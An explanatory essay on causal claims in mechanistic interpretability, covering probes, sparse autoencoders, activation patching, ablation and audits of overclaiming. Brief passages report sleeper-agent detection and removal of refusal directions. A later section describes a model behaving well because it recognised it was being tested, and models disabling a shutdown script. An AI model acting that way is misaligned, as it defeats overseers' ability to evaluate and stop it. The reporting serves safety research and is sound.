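# From "This Feature Activates for This Concept" to Causal Claims Tested by Intervention

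## What does "this feature activates for this concept" claim, and what does it leave open?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and the learned weights used to compute them, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. A common finding is that some internal quantity is high when a concept is present in the text and low when it is absent. A researcher who sees a unit respond to the word "blue" and to little else may call it a blue unit, which makes it easy to conclude that the network uses the unit to process text about blue things.

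The observation that a unit activates for a concept is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the network uses the unit. To test that, someone has to change the unit's value and see whether the output changes as expected. Which values can be changed depends on how the network is built.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Each position has a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a fixed encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*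 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers take their input from it.

A standard layer has two parts, the attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and maps the result back. The numbers in that space are the MLP's neurons.

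Leaving aside a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the encoding of the input and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP of each layer. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete or replace one term and let the rest of the network run. The edit can reach the output by two routes: directly, because the edited term is itself part of the final sum, and through later layers, which take the altered stream as their input and may add something different to it.

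### Features, autoencoders, probes and circuits

Single neurons are awkward units for describing a network because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

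Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions, or subspaces of several dimensions, in the space of activations. For a direction v, the strength of the feature on an input is the projection of the activation h onto v. Researchers don't all define the word this way. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature both predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature only as a subspace and leave its meaning to be settled by experiment. This geometric definition is more convenient for testing because a researcher can pick out a feature before knowing whether it stands for anything.

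A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces many candidate features at once, without labelled examples. It is a separate small network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up learned directions in the proportions that z gives. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

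The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Neither term involves a concept or what the network goes on to do with h. A person or another language model supplies the concept afterwards by looking at the texts on which a coefficient is largest and writing a label. For this reason, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) class sparse autoencoders as correlational in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*.

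A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict from a layer's activations whether a concept the researcher chose in advance is present. If it predicts well on new examples, the concept is decodable from that layer.

A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour. This is a causal claim, so supporting it requires more than a record of which parts were active.

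### The weak claim and its gaps

Taken literally, "this feature activates for this concept" means that the feature's activation and the concept occur together on some set of inputs. A complete claim would specify the inputs, how to decide whether the concept is present, and the measure of association.

Claims of this kind can be useful even without causal evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The detector was a single direction, the average difference between activations on pairs of prompts such as a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". Its score separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). That is enough for an alarm, whether or not the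 model's bad behaviour depends on that direction, as long as later inputs resemble the tested ones.

The correlation between a feature's activation and a concept doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which matters a great deal for an explanation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Activations can likewise carry information that the model doesn't use, left over from earlier processing.

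A probe's success may not show even that much. Linear probes on BERT, an early transformer, predict parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy, but as Joshi and colleagues recount, probes of similar capacity can also reach high accuracy on randomly assigned labels, so some of the accuracy comes from the probe itself. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found regions "predictive" of social emotions in a dead fish.

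A concept can be decodable from a model's activations even if a given behaviour makes little use of it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests this in OLMo-3, an open language model whose developers also released its intermediate training states. A linear probe decoded moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 states examined. Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 matched pairs of requests and, in the finished model, swapped progressively larger parts of the "moral subspace" between the two requests in each pair. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about what a single "harm" direction accounts for. Roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. This is one model and a small sample, and a similar swap in Llama-3.1-8B suggested that refusal there does depend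 on broad moral content, a difference that the probe's perfect accuracy could not have revealed.

Even where the network does use something that correlates with the concept, it may not be using the concept itself. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request did so because of toxicity or because of superficial correlates of toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. If nearly every toxic example in the test set mentions such a group, a feature for toxicity and a feature for those mentions will look the same. But a model that refuses because of the mentions would also refuse harmless questions about minorities. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a feature labeled "honesty". If honest answers in the comparison set also tend to be formal, "formality" fits equally well. They conclude that a label applies to a feature only together with the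 set of contrasts behind it, and that the set should be reported with the label.

The remaining gap is whether the pattern holds on other kinds of input. A pattern that holds on encyclopaedia text may fail on code or on a prompt written to defeat it. Collecting more inputs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show whether the pattern holds on different kinds.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

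The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which give these gaps a common vocabulary. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) lists them as association ("seeing"), intervention ("doing") and counterfactuals ("imagining"). Information from one level can answer questions only at that level or below. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues named this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021).

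Let h be the activation at some point in the network and y the output. At the level of association, the basic quantity is p(y | h), which is how often the output is y among runs where the activation happened to be h. At the level of intervention, it is p(y | do(h := h′)), which is how often the output is y when the researcher sets the activation to h′ in every run, whatever the prompt, and the rest of the network computes as usual. The two can differ widely because selecting runs where h was high also selects a certain kind of prompt, along with everything else such prompts set off in the network. The do-operation keeps the same mix of prompts and changes only the activation.

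Joshi and colleagues work through the levels with refusal as their example.

A researcher gathers prompts, records the activation h at one layer, and notes whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0). If p(y | h) differs from p(y), the activation predicts refusal. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

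In an intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference supports the causal claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. For example, Reblitz-Richardson reports that removing a single refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate on the test prompts from 0.25 to 0.00, while its moral judgements stayed about the same.

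Such a result still does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. Refusals on safety grounds clustered together, apart from refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Adding any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between more refusal and more needless refusal, but ablation, which removes a direction's contribution, showed that several refusal components remained. An experimenter who had tried only one direction and seen refusals rise would have had a correct result, but could easily have drawn too simple a conclusion from it.

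The third kind of question, the **counterfactual**, concerns a single event. For example, a model complied with a jailbreak prompt x₀ when its activation was h₀, and the researcher asks which change to the activation would have made it refuse. This means finding an h′ such that y_{h←h′}(x₀), the output for the same prompt with h′ in place of h₀, is a refusal. The answer supports a claim about that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables interact.

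Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, carries out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional findings stated too strongly. That seems too strict when the question is about raw activations. A researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one number changed, so the background conditions are known exactly. The objection is much stronger when the question is about a concept. "Would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?" can't be answered until someone specifies which change to the activations counts as representing harm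 and what else should stay the same.

### Why a perfect correlation fits several stories

Two terms from statistics help explain what is wrong when a claim goes beyond its evidence. The estimand is the exact quantity a study is trying to measure. One estimand is the accuracy of a probe on a given population of texts. Another is the average change in refusal rate on a given set of prompts when the researcher sets h to h′. A paper may report both under the heading "the refusal feature". Identification concerns whether the evidence, together with stated assumptions, singles out one answer among the rivals. It is separate from precision, since a study can measure a correlation to four decimal places without ruling out any rival explanation.

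In an invented example, half of a set of prompts are harmful. An early layer computes a signal u, which is 1 on the harmful prompts and 0 on the others. A later feature h copies u. The model refuses all the harmful prompts and none of the others, so h predicts refusal perfectly, with a refusal rate of 100% when h = 1 and 0% when h = 0. At least four different causal structures would produce the same rates.

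| What refusal depends on | Refusal rate after do(h := 1) | Refusal rate after do(h := 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h alone | 100% | 0% |
| u alone, with h a by-product | 50% | 50% |
| either one (u or h is enough) | 100% | 50% |
| both together (u and h must be 1) | 50% | 0% |

In the second row, u is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the behaviour. The feature is then an excellent predictor of refusal but has no influence on it. No amount of further observation would reveal this, because u and h match on every natural run. Setting h by hand breaks the match, and researchers can distinguish all four cases if they set h both on and off. If they only switch the feature on, they cannot distinguish the first row from the third, and if they only switch it off, they cannot distinguish the first from the fourth.

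Some rival explanations remain possible after both interventions. Suppose every harmful prompt in the set contains an alarming word and no harmless prompt does. Then u might be a signal of harm or of alarming words, and every figure in the table would be the same either way. Joshi and colleagues call a group of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. Telling these two explanations apart requires different prompts, such as a history question about bombings or a dangerous request in bland words.

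Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem even before anyone asks about behaviour. If an encoder and decoder reconstruct the activations well, they will do so equally well after the coefficients are mixed in any reversible way, provided the decoder undoes the mixing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of one solution with separate coefficients for speech and music, and an equally good one in which both coefficients blend the two. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but it does not guarantee a single solution, and several sparse dictionaries can score about the same. A low training loss therefore cannot show that the network uses the directions the autoencoder found.

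Closing such gaps takes both new evidence and assumptions, and the assumptions need to be stated explicitly. Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list some for each common method. For example, inferring a mechanism from activation patching assumes that the patch has not activated a parallel pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Inferring causes from the features of a sparse autoencoder assumes that its dictionary matches the network's own units and is not an arbitrary rotation of them. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification", because a high score shows that an explanation agrees with the measurements, but a rival explanation may agree with them just as well.

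## How often do interpretability papers claim more than their evidence shows?

Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how often researchers make causal claims that their evidence doesn't support. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, and Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would justify a causal reading. Both found a large gap between the claims and their support, but neither audit is precise enough to give a rate for the whole field.

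### Wording compared with method

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They scored each claim's method and wording separately from 1 to 3, matching Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. For methods, probing scores 1; patching, ablation and steering score 2; and a few stricter tests, such as a proof that the mechanism is unique, score 3. For wording, "predicts" and "is decodable from" score 1; "mediates" and "is sufficient for" score 2; and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" score 3. A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method.

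Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) were stronger than their evidence supported. Of these, 76 were one level too strong, typically a patching result written up as "the circuit", and 23 were two levels too strong, such as a probing result written up as something the model "encodes". Claims in abstracts were overstated about as often as claims elsewhere (53.3% against 52.9%), so the limited space in abstracts does not explain the overstatement. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%.

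Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the coding, reading the papers, extracting the claims and scoring them under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rescored every claim using the same codebook. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 each for the wording and the gap. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement, so the wording scores fell short. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models, and Opus 4.5 found only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. The choice of coder therefore affects the estimate at least as much as the sampling error that the confidence interval measures.

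Much of the disagreement is about what words mean. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", in which case a probe is all the evidence they need. Joshi and colleagues classify the word inconsistently. Their codebook puts "encodes" at level 3, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Their coders also scored hedged claims ("may encode") as if they were unhedged. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that exceeded the evidence only because of a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate of overclaiming fell to 47%. They say the result measures how readers could take a claim, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are wrong. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which is strong wording for its methods, but several groups have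 since replicated its findings.

### A search for stated assumptions

Lin and Liu began with ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (testing whether a simpler causal model predicts how the network responds to interventions). They picked the papers deliberately, and a single coder searched the main text of each. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six mentioned some assumptions in passing, and four mentioned none. Five papers used a validation metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without separately stating any assumptions. Three more did so with caveats. The other two kept metrics and assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

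Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. Their agreement varied a good deal by question. Cohen's κ, like α, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Question about the paper | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does it disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could falsify them? | 77% | 0.52 |
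| Does a validation metric take the place of assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders often disagreed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that substituted a metric for assumptions when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they resolved them against the papers.

Lin and Liu's firmest result, in their view, is that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions. This result is weaker than it looks because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. An abstract doesn't list a paper's sections, so the coders could hardly have found one on assumptions. The real evidence that such sections are missing comes from the ten papers whose main text the first coder searched.

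### Four ways a claim outgrows its evidence

The audits' descriptions of error types are more useful than their percentages. Joshi and colleagues list seven common gaps between evidence and claim. The table below covers four of these gaps and rewords one claim for each.

| Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From decodable to used | "The model encodes birth year along this direction." | "A linear probe can read birth year from the model's activations along this direction." |
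| From sufficient to necessary | "The model needs these heads to answer correctly." | "Copying these heads' activations from a successful run restores the correct answer on our prompts." |
| From a circuit to the circuit | "This is the circuit for the task." | "This is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. We found it with these settings, and others may exist." |
| From steerable to represented | "The model represents formality as this direction." | "Adding this direction makes the model's answers more formal on our prompts." |

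The birth-year example comes from *Pretty Linear Liars*, in which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes to predict people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". To test a probe's direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the 1980s.

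A probe fitted by ordinary least squares predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it. But swapping values along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty on large weights, fitted the data less well, but swaps along its direction cut the error to 7.1. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by how well the swaps worked, so causal evidence helped select this probe.

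The formula for the probe's weights explains the difference. Along each principal component of the activations (a set of uncorrelated axes), the weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation and birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along that axis, n is the number of prompts and λ is the penalty. Even on an axis that has nothing to do with birth year, c will not be exactly zero in a finite sample. Its typical size is proportional to σ/√n. Without a penalty, the weight is then proportional to 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. The least-squares probe therefore puts most of its weight on axes that barely vary and that the model doesn't use. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, and these weights shrink towards zero.

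Testing the probe on new data catches some of these failures. The least-squares probe's error on birth years rose from 0.05 to 0.38 for people outside its training data. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new data, and steering along its directions still had almost no effect. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) report in *Decodability is Not Causality* that, for a probe that separates true from false statements, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that affect the model's behaviour.

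An intervention can show that a component is sufficient without showing that it is necessary. If copying some heads' activations from a successful run into a failing one restores the correct answer, those heads are sufficient to restore it, given the rest of the network. But other heads might also restore it, and the model might still answer correctly without the ones that were copied. To test whether those heads are necessary, a researcher has to remove them from a successful run.

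Necessity doesn't establish a component's role either, as Quirke (2026) shows in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to questions about adding and subtracting clock times by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Yet this head seems to carry general context that the model needs whatever the operation, rather than information about which operation to perform. When Quirke copied its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.21, less than the 1.34 rise from a control patch between questions asking for the same operation.

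Calling a result "the circuit" implies that there is only one. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". He varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as the ablation method and the evaluation metric, using only options from published code. Half of all pairs of the resulting circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. A summary of each circuit's size and location differed in 73% of pairs, and one of the two most common summaries placed the behaviour in the early layers while the other placed it in the late layers. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since a circuit of 10 connections can't overlap much with one of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the summary, the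 location still differed in 27% of pairs, against 38% for random circuits. The method therefore does better than chance but doesn't find a unique circuit, at least for this model and task.

Different choices can also lead published papers to conflicting conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their experiments weren't comparable.

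*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that steering also can't show which vector the model uses, because different vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activations changes the model's output scores by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If J maps some other nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have roughly the same effect. The argument needs a single v₀ that J maps to zero on every prompt, which is a strong condition because J changes with the prompt.

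Joshi and colleagues tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to the trait, with an average effect size of 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other (below 0.2 is conventionally negligible). They also found that vectors extracted by two different methods had similar effects despite pointing in different directions. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. This could mean that many directions steer sentiment equally well, or that neither vector had much effect. The mathematical argument is a better reason for caution than these experiments. As support for a claim that a direction represents a concept, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of prompt, is specific to the concept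 and combines predictably with other interventions.

### Validation and identification

In all four gaps, the evidence fits the claim but also fits rival claims, which illustrates Lin and Liu's slogan that validation is not identification. For each common method, Lin and Liu list the assumptions that its usual metric doesn't test.

| Method | Usual metric | Assumptions needed for the causal claim |
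|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The chosen components cover all the causal pathways; the patch doesn't switch on a dormant one; the metric captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is steered | The dictionary recovers the model's own features; they don't split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matter are missing |
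| Causal abstraction | Agreement between the network and the simpler model under matching interventions | The correspondence between the two holds under intervention; the search for it found a real one and not an artefact |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour is due to the concept |

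Researchers can test some of these assumptions. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. This finding is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's own features.

Lin and Liu propose that conferences ask five things of a paper that uses causal language. It should:

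1. state in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association;
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

They apply the norm to the best-known circuit for the indirect-object task, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Under the norm, Wang and colleagues would have listed the assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and tested it. Other researchers raised the concern a year later that patching might activate them.

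The proposal is modeled on econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. The comparison is imperfect because economists often can't intervene, so they need assumptions to estimate any effect at all. An interpretability researcher can set an activation directly and needs very few assumptions to measure the average effect of a patch on a set of prompts. The assumptions in the table matter when the researcher also makes claims about how the network works in ordinary runs, so a paper that reports only the effect of a patch could keep its list short. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from a perfunctory checklist.

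### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs such strict causal testing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge their work by "proxy tasks", which are chosen to measure progress towards a more distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models.

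The team argues mainly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, which taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing a concrete prediction, that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would generalise better to new kinds of data, which mostly proved false. In the team's view, researchers should use whatever method does best on a well-chosen task, whether or not anyone has identified the mechanism behind it.

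Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Several internal explanations may account for the success, and some would fail in other settings. Nanda and colleagues recognise this danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

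The problem also affects Nanda and colleagues' leading example. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model behaved well in every alignment test, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of evaluation, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt that this happened, but the 8% measures hidden misalignment only if it didn't. So what looks like a practical success that needed no theory of the mechanism still depends on a question of identification.

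The objection holds for tools that make no causal claim, such as monitors, which developers can often test directly on new data. Joshi and colleagues' reply is stronger when nobody can collect such data in advance, as with models that don't exist yet.

The pragmatists are also right that causal evidence can take little work to get. Nanda and colleagues count a correct prediction of the form "intervention X will have effect Y" as success on a proxy task, and the intervention needn't touch the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. The research group Palisade later gave the same clarification to some of OpenAI's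 Codex models, which still occasionally resisted, so confusion over priorities may not explain the Codex models' behaviour.

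## Which interventions test a component's role, and what does each one show?

Researchers can choose a component's new value in several ways when they intervene on it, and each way supports a different claim. These methods are easiest to compare on a single task, and the most heavily studied task is the indirect-object task that Mahale used.

### The indirect-object task

The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out a circuit for this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, so

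logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

is positive when "Mary" is the more probable of the two. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 (e^3.56) for the correct name. A head that raises the scores of all names equally has no effect on this measure. However, the difference can also grow because the wrong name's score fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

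The circuit has 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit, while two negative name movers lower it. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name in a second way, and eight backup name movers matter mostly when the main ones are missing.

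Most tests of such claims compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one. Here, the clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt is a close copy that either changes the answer, for example by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", or removes it by using three unrelated names.

| Intervention | Prompt | New value of the activation | What a large effect supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zero | The output depends on the component's usual output, including any constant part |
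| Mean ablation | Clean | Its average over a reference set | The output depends on how the activation varies across that set |
| Resample ablation | Clean | Its value on another input | The output depends on something that differs between the inputs |
| Optimal ablation | Clean | The constant that does the least damage | No constant can stand in for the component |
| Corrupting patch | Clean | Its value on the corrupted prompt | The clean value is necessary |
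| Restoring patch | Corrupted | Its value on the clean prompt | The clean value is sufficient |
| Path patching | Clean | Its value on the corrupted prompt, passed only to chosen later components | The component affects those components directly |
| Steering | Any | Its usual value plus a multiple of a direction | Moving along the direction changes the output |

All of these interventions leave the weights, the prompt and everything computed before the component unchanged. Later components can change as a result, except in path patching, which also keeps the other attention heads at their original values unless they lie on the chosen path.

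### Four ways to remove a component

Zero is an arbitrary value for most components. Suppose a head's output along some direction is always between 4 and 6, and later layers rely on a value of about 5. Setting the head's output to zero removes the variation, which could carry information about the prompt, but it also removes the baseline of about 5. The damage to the model's output reflects both changes. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was the reason.

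They used mean ablation instead, which keeps the constant part. The result depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated, since every prompt repeats one. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

An average can be a value that no real input produces. Resample ablation avoids this by using the component's value on another input, but that value may carry misleading information. For example, one head might pass on "Alice" while the others still pass on "Mary". When the other input is a matched corrupted prompt, resample ablation is the same operation as a corrupting patch.

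Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from inserting a value that misleads or confuses later layers. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_a(X), M(X))]

where M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M_a(X) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures how far the two differ. They find a* by gradient descent. On the indirect-object task, the damage from optimal ablation of the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. By this measure, even mean ablation overstated the typical component's importance about threefold.

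Optimal ablation gives a lower bound on a component's importance. The constant that does the least damage may help other components compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component does nothing in ordinary runs.

### Patching in two directions

A restoring patch takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation overwritten by its saved clean value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report the result as a normalised recovery score:

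recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. In an invented case, the clean prompt gives 3.6. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the difference, still Mary minus John, becomes −3.4. Restoring one head brings it to −1.3. The recovery is (−1.3 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 2.1 / 7.0 = 0.30. The model still favours "John", but the head has restored 30% of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means full recovery, though scores can fall outside this range. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads together, the score was 1.04.

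For the corrupting patch, the researcher reverses the procedure, inserting activations from the corrupted prompt into a clean run and measuring how far the logit difference falls. Researchers often call restoring patches denoising and corrupting patches noising. The same copying operation is used in tests of causal abstraction, where it is called an interchange intervention.

Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they changed only the second "John", but almost every method they tried found all three when they changed the two earlier names. They also tested an older technique that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the encoding of a name. With noise, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49,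 and the name movers split their attention between the two names instead of favouring one as usual. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping names where possible.

The result of patching also depends on the measure used. If the corrupted prompt has already lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability but found it with the logit difference.

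### Necessary or sufficient?

Two toy circuits show why the direction of patching matters. In both, heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The model answers correctly in the first circuit if either head outputs 1, and in the second only if both do.

| Experiment | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt A | Correct | Wrong |
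| Clean run, corrupt A and B | Wrong | Wrong |
| Corrupted run, restore A | Correct | Wrong |
| Corrupted run, restore A and B | Correct | Correct |

A corrupting patch tests whether a component is necessary when the rest of the model is intact, and a restoring patch tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is corrupted. If either of two heads suffices for a behavior, a researcher who corrupts them one at a time would see no change and conclude that neither matters. Restoring heads one at a time would likewise miss two heads that are both needed, because restoring only one recovers nothing.

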